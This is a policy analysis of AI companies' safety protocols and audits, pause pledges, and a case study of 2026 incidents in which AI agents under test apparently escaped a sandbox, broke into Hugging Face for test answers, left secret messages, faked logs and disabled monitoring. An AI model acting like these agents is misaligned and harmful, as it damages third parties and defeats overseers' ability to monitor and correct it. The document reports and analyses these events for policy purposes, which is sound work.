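We also can't tell from the scores whether the commitments changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. But the six may already have been more careful, just as the companies that joined Responsible Care differed from the rest before the programme began.

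### Twelve safety protocols

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 promised to publish a safety protocol. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the 12 protocols published by then, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Protocols scored higher if they were detailed and firm, for example if they used "we will" rather than "we may".

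Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, OpenAI got 33 percent and Cohere came last with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, described their benchmark as aspirational because older industries had decades to develop their practices. Anthropic's score therefore doesn't mean that it had done a third of what safety requires.

A protocol that matched the best company on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median company's score.

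| Part of the protocol | Median score | Score from copying the best answers |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as risk officers and audits | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and deciding what is acceptable | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest for governance, where companies can adopt practices from banks and airlines, so it is hard to blame immature science when a company hasn't appointed a risk officer. Even the best answers on risk analysis were poor, perhaps because nobody has good methods yet. The 54 percent may be a little optimistic, since a company with weaker models can promise a lot without expecting to have to act on it. G42, an Emirati company, came third, and SaferAI had helped write its protocol.

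Outside audits of AI companies had some of the same weaknesses as audits in other industries. Anthropic promised a review about once a year but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", much like the checks by Responsible Care's certifiers. No company promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

Six other signatories of the Seoul commitments, including Mistral, had not published a protocol. Because the promise was specific, anyone could see that they had broken it, but they faced no penalty.

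### Looking for risks that nobody has listed

Most protocols cover two to four kinds of danger, usually including weapons and cyberattacks. To find and cover others, a company could give skilled testers time to explore a model without a checklist, watch for surprises after release, and have a procedure for adding new dangers to its protocol.

Hardly any company committed to a process for finding unknown risks. Nine of the 12 protocols scored zero on this, and the other three scored at most 10 percent. Amazon and G42 indicated that their testing might uncover new risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it might test for "emerging risks", but none of these companies described a process designed to find them. Nine companies scored 10 percent or less on monitoring for new risks after release.

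The first version of OpenAI's protocol, from December 2023, promised a dedicated team effort to identify new categories of risk and admitted that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". The version that Stelling and colleagues graded had dropped this promise. Its criteria for selecting risks included whether a risk is plausible and measurable. A danger that nobody has thought of can't meet these criteria until someone discovers it in another way.

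Meta gave the best explanation of how it would handle a newly discovered risk. It committed to designing new tests for any new threat its experts identified. But the process for adding a risk began only when a model could carry out an entire threat scenario, so Meta might overlook a model that could carry out most of one.

Some companies search for unknown dangers without promising to. Anthropic, for instance, published research on open-ended testing in 2022. But SB 53's duty to follow a safety framework covers only what the framework contains, so a company could stop an unwritten practice without breaking that duty. The EU's code of practice goes further than most of the protocols here, because it asks signatories to include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

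This finding weakens the argument that developers can adapt faster than legislatures, because a developer will rewrite its protocol only after noticing a problem. Like a specific law, a protocol that covers just a fixed list of dangers can miss unpredictable harms, even if the company can update it sooner.

### The difference between documents and conduct

Grades based on a company's documents can be too high or too low, because the company may do less or more than it promises. Stelling and colleagues also gave credit for having a process without judging whether it was a good one, so a company could score well for having a danger threshold even if it set that threshold far too high. The grades involved some judgement, although the researchers published their reasons for all 780.

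xAI is a good example of how far documents and conduct can diverge. In February 2025 it published a draft protocol with specific capability thresholds and a commitment to share test results. In July it released its Grok 4 model without the usual published report on the model's tests. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack abilities. The final protocol, published in August, contained no such thresholds. It also replaced a commitment to have outsiders test xAI's safeguards with a statement that the company "may" give them fuller versions of its publications.

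Longer documents don't solve the problem. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Brittney Ball (2026) highlighted Amodei's admission that although Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". He was arguing for embedded evaluators, who could look at what the company leaves out.

Audits and laws also give companies conflicting reasons for choosing their words. Public grades reward firm promises, whether or not the company keeps them. SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its framework, so the company's lawyers have a reason to prefer "may" to "will". To get firm protocols, California will probably have to require certain promises rather than only enforce the ones companies choose to make.

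### The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades AI companies about twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public material up to 3 June 2026 and questionnaires that five of the companies answered. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

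Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and Meta a D+. Two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company did better than a D+ on preparing for catastrophes that could threaten humanity's survival.

These grades are expert opinions. The panel included well-known supporters of stronger AI regulation, and the institute kept each panelist's grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much they disagreed. But the published evidence is extensive, and readers can check most of the facts behind the grades.

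Only four companies appear in all three audits.

| Company | White House commitments, 2024 | Safety protocol, 2025 | Overall grade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |

The large drop from the first column to the second doesn't mean that the companies got worse. Wang and colleagues accepted any reasonable evidence that a company had met a loosely worded promise, whereas Stelling and colleagues compared protocols with practice in the nuclear industry. Meta's protocol scored slightly above Google's because its commitments were firmer, but Meta scored well below Google when the experts also considered safety research and other practices.

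Mistral, the only EU company in the index, came last even though the EU has the strictest AI law. This is weak evidence against binding law, because the Commission couldn't yet enforce its rules for these models in June 2026. Companies that follow the EU's code also give their safety frameworks to the AI Office, so the experts may not have seen everything Mistral had written. Five American developers published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the EU and the United States. The laws may have prompted this, but the companies might have done it anyway.

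### Promises to pause

In the panel's most serious finding, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to certain dangers. Some of the companies now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the voluntary system as eroding before governments had put a durable alternative in place.

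Anthropic's protocols support the finding. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, the company promised to pause training if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. Under later versions, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer had built an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that this would add little to the total risk. Version 3, in February 2026, removed the promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic now expected to delay development only if it believed both that it was ahead of other developers and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

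Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace of development, and the world might end up less safe. It also found that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold, and that it couldn't achieve the strongest security without government help. In place of the old promise, Anthropic said it would publish safety goals and regular risk reports, and it listed separately the precautions it thought the whole industry should take.

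The argument about less careful developers is reasonable and matches the race between two firms described earlier. But it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Anthropic may have since learned that governments and rivals wouldn't follow quickly enough. The promise may also have been easier to make when the company didn't expect to have to keep it soon.

"Weakened" describes OpenAI's record better than "withdrawn". Under its 2023 protocol, OpenAI would stop developing a model if the risk remained "critical" after safeguards. The April 2025 version still committed it to "halt further development" at critical levels until suitable safeguards were ready. But OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protections. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the change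 didn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. It also promised to remain more protective than the rival.

The reasoning behind such clauses is that one company's caution protects few people if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. But if two companies have such clauses, a small reduction in safeguards by one can justify a reduction by the other, and then another by the first. Stelling and colleagues warned that standards across the industry could fall this way. OpenAI's conditions make this less likely, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

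Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the index's panel, told the Future of Life Institute that companies are now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes further than the protocols, which allow companies to continue but don't commit them to releasing unsafe models.

SB 53 probably wouldn't have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge. The company published a separate, less comprehensive framework in December 2025 to comply with the act, and treats its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Even if the pledge had been in the SB 53 framework, Anthropic could have removed it and would only have had to publish the change and a justification. That requirement would make more difference to a company like xAI, which weakened its commitments in 2025 without a clear explanation.

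### Do protocols change what companies do?

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger security for its weights and additional filters against help with biological and chemical weapons. The company hadn't confirmed that the model was dangerous enough to need these safeguards, but it could no longer rule this out, and its protocol required them in that case. Two months later, OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as having "high" biological capability under its own protocol. These are fairly good examples of protocols working, because each company had defined the trigger and the response beforehand and then did what it had said it would do.

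But about a week before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard the model had to meet. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with access to the systems that handle the model's weights. The protocol required Anthropic to add safeguards, but the company could still change the standard shortly before having to meet it.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on model capabilities to projects such as alignment.

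The six-week pause in pretraining could hurt Anthropic's competitive position. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is therefore evidence that a company will sometimes risk losing ground to competitors for the sake of safety, even when no law requires it. It is weaker evidence that protocols work, since Amodei presented it as a recent decision to adopt a higher standard, not as something an existing rule had required.

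OpenAI also paused, but in response to an incident. According to Axios, Altman said the Hugging Face break-in in July had forced the company to stop training its models for a time.

Decisions like these are hard for outsiders to anticipate or check. When Anthropic made earlier, temporary changes to its pace, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler welcomed them but told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". A rival is unlikely to match a delay that it can't predict or confirm. Embedded evaluators could help confirm a delay, because they would see when a company started training.

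### How much time the delay and the 14-day wait buy

Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants legislators to require a similar wait of 60 to 90 days.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thought this was slightly too low. Anthropic loses much less than six weeks of progress because the rest of its research continues during the delay.

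The waiting period would matter more if Anthropic kept to it for every new model while AI research was becoming automated.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the company's previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and 37 days is about 10 percent of one year, or 5 percent of two.

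Häggström, who wants companies to stop altogether, was harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland was more positive. He called the wait "non-negligible" and saw some value in practising the technique, although he also favours a pause in AI research and thinks making the risk very small would take many years.

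These estimates are uncertain, and their agreement is weak evidence because both come from one model. They also measure only lost time. If 100 people spend the six weeks on security and alignment instead of capabilities, they do 600 weeks of work, which would take one person more than 11 years. This work might reduce the danger considerably even if the next model arrives only a few days later. Nobody has measured whether it does, and an outsider would have trouble finding out from what Anthropic publishes.

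### Why the audits can't show whether protocols reduce incidents

A company that publishes detailed safety reports but has ten serious incidents a year could easily do better in all three audits than one that publishes almost nothing and has one incident. Wang and colleagues looked for public evidence of promised actions, and Stelling and colleagues graded documents. The Summer 2026 index added an indicator for major safety incidents, but it assesses how companies respond to harm rather than how often they cause it. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautioned that the index's scores don't certify how safely models perform in use.

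Researchers could try comparing the scores with incident records, but they would have very few companies to work with. The four companies in the table above can be ranked in 24 ways, so even if a better protocol always went with fewer incidents, there would be about a 4 percent chance of that happening by luck. The companies also differ in how many people use their models and how much freedom they give their agents, which could affect the number of incidents more than a protocol does.

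The comparison would also depend on companies admitting their incidents. OpenAI, which scored highest on the White House commitments, took months to disclose some of what its agents did in 2026.

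## The AI agent incidents of 2026 as a test of laws and protocols

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. At the time, OpenAI had a published safety protocol, SB 53 had been in force for six months, and much broader laws in California and the EU also applied to the company. We can therefore compare how several kinds of requirement worked in the same incident.

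### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the company had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from attacking computer systems, so that the test would measure their ability accurately. The test ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have had no access to the open internet. The agents found a way out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

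About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. The complaint alleges roughly 17,600 hostile actions and two weeks of full-time repair work for Hugging Face's security team (Arntz, 2026, *OpenAI lost control of AI agents over 80 times, California alleges*). The agents accessed five customer datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing models and datasets.

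The attack lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face detected it, stopped it and made it public on 16 July. OpenAI has said it did not know it had lost control of its agents until Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. OpenAI announced its agents' role on 21 July.

OpenAI had some earlier warning, because it noticed irregular activity in May, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the local news site Mission Local. The most detailed outside account comes from METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations that OpenAI allowed to investigate. But OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards or its response had worked. The public therefore knows much more about what the agents did than about what OpenAI's staff knew.

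### What OpenAI's protocol covered and missed

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety protocol, the Preparedness Framework, set capability thresholds for three dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that improves itself. In February 2026, Altman said a new coding model was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity, Fortune reported. But under that version of the framework, a "high" rating mainly required safeguards before release, and only a "critical" rating also required them during development.

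This left less protection while OpenAI was testing its models with their filters off. OpenAI had to turn the filters off to measure how well the models could hack, because the filters would have made them refuse. The tests therefore needed stronger containment and closer supervision, and California alleges that OpenAI had neither. According to Arntz, the state says that OpenAI promised continuous monitoring but didn't watch the models' reasoning live in the relevant environments.

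People had also disagreed about what the protocol required. In February, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the coding model without safeguards that the protocol demanded. OpenAI argued that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that the wording was ambiguous. In September, the group complained that OpenAI had released newer models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Both complaints are allegations, but they point to a weakness in SB 53's approach, because a company that writes an unclear protocol can later argue for the reading that suits it.

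After the break-in, OpenAI said it was building more isolated test environments, further restricting internet access and adding monitoring. It paused for two weeks one kind of training on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It later created a framework for identifying and disclosing cases where models act against the company's intentions. In November it announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing, according to Mills (2026) in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*.

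These changes address the period before release, where the old protocol was weakest, but more monitoring may not be enough. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press). METR has also told Congress that many frontier companies mainly use other AI systems to monitor the models they test (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

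### SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

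The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) sets out the four kinds of incident the act defines. Three require actual harm to people or very large losses.

- Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or stealing them, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. No public account says that anyone was hurt in the break-in.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk counts if the risk has materialised, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. If 50 people had spent two weeks repairing Hugging Face's systems at $5,000 a week each, the work would have cost $500,000, or 0.05 percent of that amount.
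- Loss of control of a frontier model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents, but they injured nobody.
- Deception counts without any injury if a model uses it against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

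The act's definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks by a model. But according to the committee's analysis, legislators narrowed some kinds of critical safety incident during the bill's passage to those that cause harm. The clause on loss of control requires an injury, so it doesn't apply if a model escapes its developer's control and breaks into another company without hurting anyone. The act mostly excludes accidents that hurt nobody, even though officials can use them to anticipate worse ones.

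### Was the break-in part of an evaluation?

Only the deception clause could plausibly have covered the break-in. According to Mission Local's account of the METR report, the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs is a fairly clear case of deceiving the developer to get around its monitoring.

The exclusion for evaluations is harder to interpret. KQED concluded that the act "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. This reading is reasonable because OpenAI had removed the models' filters and asked them to hack, and hackers commonly hide their tracks. On this view, the deception occurred during a test that invited it, even though the agents went much further than OpenAI intended.

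But the words "this behavior" seem to refer to deceiving the developer, and the test was designed to measure hacking. Suppose a locksmiths' school asks students to open a practice lock, and one of them breaks into the examiner's office for the answers and then edits the security footage. Few people would say the exam was designed to bring out the cover-up, since its purpose was to test skill with locks. The agents had also left the test environment by the time they attacked Hugging Face. On this narrower reading, the exclusion covers experiments that deliberately tempt a model to deceive its developer, which a hacking test doesn't do.

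The narrower reading fits the exclusion's wording better and also better explains its likely purpose. When researchers set out to provoke deception in a closed laboratory and succeed, they learn little about new dangers to the public, so having to report every case would be a nuisance. Deception that occurs during a test of something else teaches them a great deal about such dangers.

Even on that reading, someone would have to decide whether the break-in demonstrated a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe. Hundreds of agents attacked a real company without being told to, which is evidence that they could attack a hospital or a power grid. But the damage was small, and the act doesn't specify how large an increase in risk is material. The reporting duty would also apply only if training the models took more than 10^26 operations.

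California's officials seem to have disagreed about the danger. The emergency services office said the event fell short of the threshold, whereas the attorney general, Rob Bonta, later argued that a future loss of control could put at risk any product or service that relies on a computer system. No court has ruled on the deception clause. A rule with an exact deadline can still depend on vague words. OpenAI would have had 15 days to report an incident, but nobody could be sure whether this event counted as one.

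A report would probably have added little for Hugging Face. OpenAI announced its agents' role on 21 July, days after learning of it, so it probably acted within the 15-day limit. A report to the state would also have been exempt from California's public records law. The definition matters more for incidents that the victim doesn't notice or the company doesn't announce.

### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

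Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, told Mission Local he believed it would have covered the incident because it had "multiple state pathways" that could trigger it. The governor's office replied that the question left out SB 53, which Wiener also wrote and which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

SB 1047's final text gives Wiener's claim some support. It would have required developers to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. A model acting on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls, would have counted if it demonstrably increased the risk of a "critical harm", even if it injured no one. Critical harms included mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, and other harms of comparable severity.

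OpenAI could still have disputed whether the break-in demonstrably increased that risk, which is much the same question as whether it "materially increased" risk under SB 53. SB 1047 didn't require developers to assess a model's dangers before using it solely for training or "reasonable evaluation". But its definition of a reportable incident had no such exception, so SB 1047 would have avoided the hardest dispute about the deception clause.

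Reporting a break-in faster doesn't prevent it. The shutdown switch that SB 1047 required would have helped only if somebody knew there was a reason to use it, and OpenAI didn't know until Hugging Face called.

The bill's annual independent audits could have made more difference. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, argued that mandatory audits and an obligation to take additional measures could have helped prevent such incidents. An auditor who looked at the test environment might have noticed that nobody was watching it closely. But the auditor would have had to examine how the safeguards worked, which the certifiers in Responsible Care apparently didn't do. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would, "very roughly", have sped up state AI policy by about two years. That estimate seems a little high, since SB 53 took effect in California 16 months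 after the legislature passed SB 1047.

Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the eight members of Congress who had written to Newsom about the bill, said they didn't regret opposing it. Khanna would prefer a federal institute that regulates reinforcement learning, which he blamed for the incident.

### OpenAI's request to extend SB 53

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation. Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it.

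By making the request, OpenAI concedes that a model can be dangerous before it is released. Policymakers have tended to think the danger begins at release, and Calvin said that it helps to have OpenAI tell them otherwise. The Next Web also reported a more cynical view from Pranav Dixit of Business Insider, who pointed out that OpenAI could advertise how powerful its unreleased models were and then take credit for slowing them down. Both views can be true, and OpenAI's motives don't change what its proposed wording would cover.

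OpenAI defined the serious incidents narrowly, as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. That definition fits the Hugging Face break-in almost exactly. The table applies it to that event and to others that companies disclosed or journalists uncovered in 2026, regardless of whether each model was still in training or evaluation. Most of the examples come from the state's lawsuit and a separate complaint by four nonprofits, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

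| Event | Would OpenAI's wording cover it? |
|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face | Yes. They bypassed its security and reached customer datasets |
| An OpenAI agent gets into an Australian government health database | Probably, if it could have reached confidential records |
| OpenAI agents hijack a German website | Unclear. Taking over a website needn't expose confidential information |
| Anthropic's Claude gets past a paywall to vote-count data in Georgia | Unclear. A paywall may be a security control, but vote counts are hardly confidential |
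| An Anthropic model sends Philadelphia police a false report | No. Anybody can send the police a report |
| Agents gain administrator access to OpenAI's own systems | No. OpenAI isn't a third party |
| Agents disable OpenAI's monitoring | No, for the same reason |

The requested wording would therefore cover a repeat of the last incident but could easily miss a new kind. The events inside OpenAI are perhaps the most worrying omissions, because an agent that can disable its developer's monitoring may be able to do other things the developer never discovers. OpenAI's separate request for stronger internal security might reduce such events, but under this definition the company wouldn't have to treat them as serious incidents.

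Legislators could write a wider trigger without predicting the harm. For example, a developer might have to report any case in which a model exceeded its limits and either affected someone outside the company or compromised the company's own systems or monitoring. This wording would cover every event in the table, provided the developer hadn't authorised the model's actions. It would still miss some surprises, such as serious damage caused by a model that stayed within badly chosen limits. A final clause could cover any other event that a reasonable developer would consider a serious warning.

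A broad definition of what must be reported would produce more reports, many of them about trivial events. A small office could read eighty short notices a year, which is fewer than two a week. Thousands would be much harder to handle, and the nonprofits say in their complaint that companies were investigating thousands of autonomous attacks and similar events by the autumn. The state could ask for a few lines about each event and a full report only on those its staff select. False alarms would then take little work, so the definition could be broad.

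OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session, and The Next Web reported doubts that there was time to act on it. SB 53 does provide for regular review, as Newsom's office says, but that review concerns which models and developers the act covers, not what counts as a critical safety incident.

### California's suit under two broad laws

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older than frontier AI.

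The Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful", "unfair" and "fraudulent" business practices. An unlawful practice breaks some other law, and a fraudulent one is likely to mislead the public. Courts largely decide what counts as unfair. A public nuisance interferes with rights shared by a community or many people. A factory that pollutes a town's air is a traditional example, and Bonta argues that unsafe tests of AI agents similarly endanger everyone who uses an internet-connected computer.

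Neither law mentions AI, computing thresholds or injuries, so the state doesn't have to show that the break-in fits a listed category. A specific hacking law might be harder to apply. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that a foreign state that deliberately carried out the same intrusion would probably have violated the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But that law generally requires intentional access to a computer, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The broad laws allow a court to consider whether OpenAI's own conduct was misleading, unfair or dangerous.

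Much of the case concerns OpenAI's promises. The complaint says that the company assured the public it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, and that it broke its own internal policies. If a court agrees that the assurances were misleading, it will have penalised OpenAI for not living up to statements it made voluntarily. A broad consumer law can therefore make a company's promises partly enforceable, even when no AI law requires the company to keep them. It may also lead companies to promise less, a drawback it shares with SB 53. The unfairness and nuisance claims limit this drawback, because a company can't avoid them by saying nothing.

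Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. If the state can prove there were such signs, they are the strongest part of its argument. Almost any accident looks foreseeable afterwards, and a judge who knows the outcome may struggle to assess fairly what OpenAI's staff should have expected.

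The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, remove the nuisance, return improperly obtained money and give up related profits. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. But courts can count violations in other ways. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge had imposed $1,250 for each misleading communication. The penalty for OpenAI could therefore be trivial or very large. An order that changed how the company tests its models might matter more than the penalty.

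OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It listed the steps it had taken since July, including a detailed technical report, a separate independent report and stronger safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's culture alone was to blame, but OpenAI may still have been careless.

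The four nonprofits had already sued five companies under the same Unfair Competition Law on 12 November. They argue that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent further harm and must be stopped. Private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property, so they may have more trouble establishing their right to sue than the attorney general. The nonprofits' suit shows how unpredictable a broad standard can be for companies. The state is asking a court to require safer testing, while the nonprofits are using the same legal wording to challenge frontier development itself.

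No ruling in the state's case had been reported by early December 2026. A frontier model may be obsolete within a year or two, but cases like this can take much longer. California local governments began a public nuisance case against makers of lead paint in 2000, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

### More than 80 incidents, 27 of them published

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reported a further allegation that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, which would be at most a third.

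The comparison doesn't show how serious the unpublished incidents were. In some, an agent may have briefly reached a website it shouldn't have, while others, according to the complaint, gave agents access to other organisations' systems. OpenAI may also have been working through the list, since it published several batches during the autumn. Its statement to the Associated Press after the suit didn't address the count.

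The figures are still useful evidence about voluntary disclosure. OpenAI published far more than the law required, but it chose which incidents to publish and when. Information Age reported that an OpenAI agent breached a portal for Australian Medicare data in June and that the Australian government didn't hear of it until September. Reuters, rather than OpenAI, revealed in early September that agents had hijacked the German website in May.

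California learned the larger figure because Bonta's office was investigating. He served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The state says the company answered its subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted letters. If so, the power to demand documents under a broad law has produced the number but not yet the details. A specific duty to report each loss of control would have left the state less to dispute, because OpenAI would have had to send the details without a subpoena.

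### The EU's research exemption

The AI Act's duty to mitigate systemic risks seems to fit the break-in well, because the duty covers risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model. The voluntary code's deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach fits the break-in better than SB 53's definitions do, because the deadline doesn't depend on anyone being hurt.

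But Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development of AI models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Lawyers dispute whether this exemption covers OpenAI's hacking test. If it does, the duty doesn't apply.

In OpenAI's favor, the company was testing models in its own research environment, which is what the exemption describes. European legislators wanted developers to be able to experiment before releasing a product, and a company that had to meet every duty during every experiment might do its research elsewhere.

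The Commission could point to the wording in reply. The duty to mitigate systemic risks explicitly mentions development, and that word would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI would answer, correctly, that it never meant to test its agents on the real internet, but Hugging Face's systems were real.

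The Commission's best reply may be that at least one of the models had already been released. KQED quoted OpenAI as saying that the attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, an exemption for testing before release shouldn't cover further tests of it. The Commission would then have to show how much of the attack each model carried out, and it would need OpenAI's records to do so.

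Timing could cause another dispute, because the Commission gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August. OpenAI might argue that it can't be fined for anything it did before that date. The Commission could still demand information and order changes, which may be more useful than a fine.

So far the EU has moved more slowly than California. The Commission sent its information requests in October, soon after Bonta served his subpoena. California sued in November, but in early December the Commission was still deciding whether to open formal investigations, as Stanciuc reported. Both jurisdictions' AI laws have the same kind of problem. SB 53's deception clause excludes some evaluations and the AI Act excludes some research, apparently because their drafters expected that events in a laboratory would not affect anything outside it.

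### Could any of these requirements have prevented the break-in?

OpenAI's protocol, SB 53, California's broad laws and the EU's duties were all in force in July 2026, and none of them prevented the break-in. The break-in is weak evidence that they prevent nothing, because nobody can count the attacks that a company avoided by being more careful. It also can't show whether voluntary protocols or binding laws work better, because OpenAI was subject to both and SB 53 had made parts of its protocol binding. Researchers would need to compare OpenAI with a similar company under different rules.

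We can learn more from the break-in about detection and disclosure. OpenAI's monitoring missed the attack, and the victim detected it. The officials who would have received a report said SB 53 didn't require one. OpenAI chose to disclose this incident quickly, but apparently didn't publish many others. California's broad laws could deal with the gap in SB 53, but Bonta didn't file his suit until four months after the attack.

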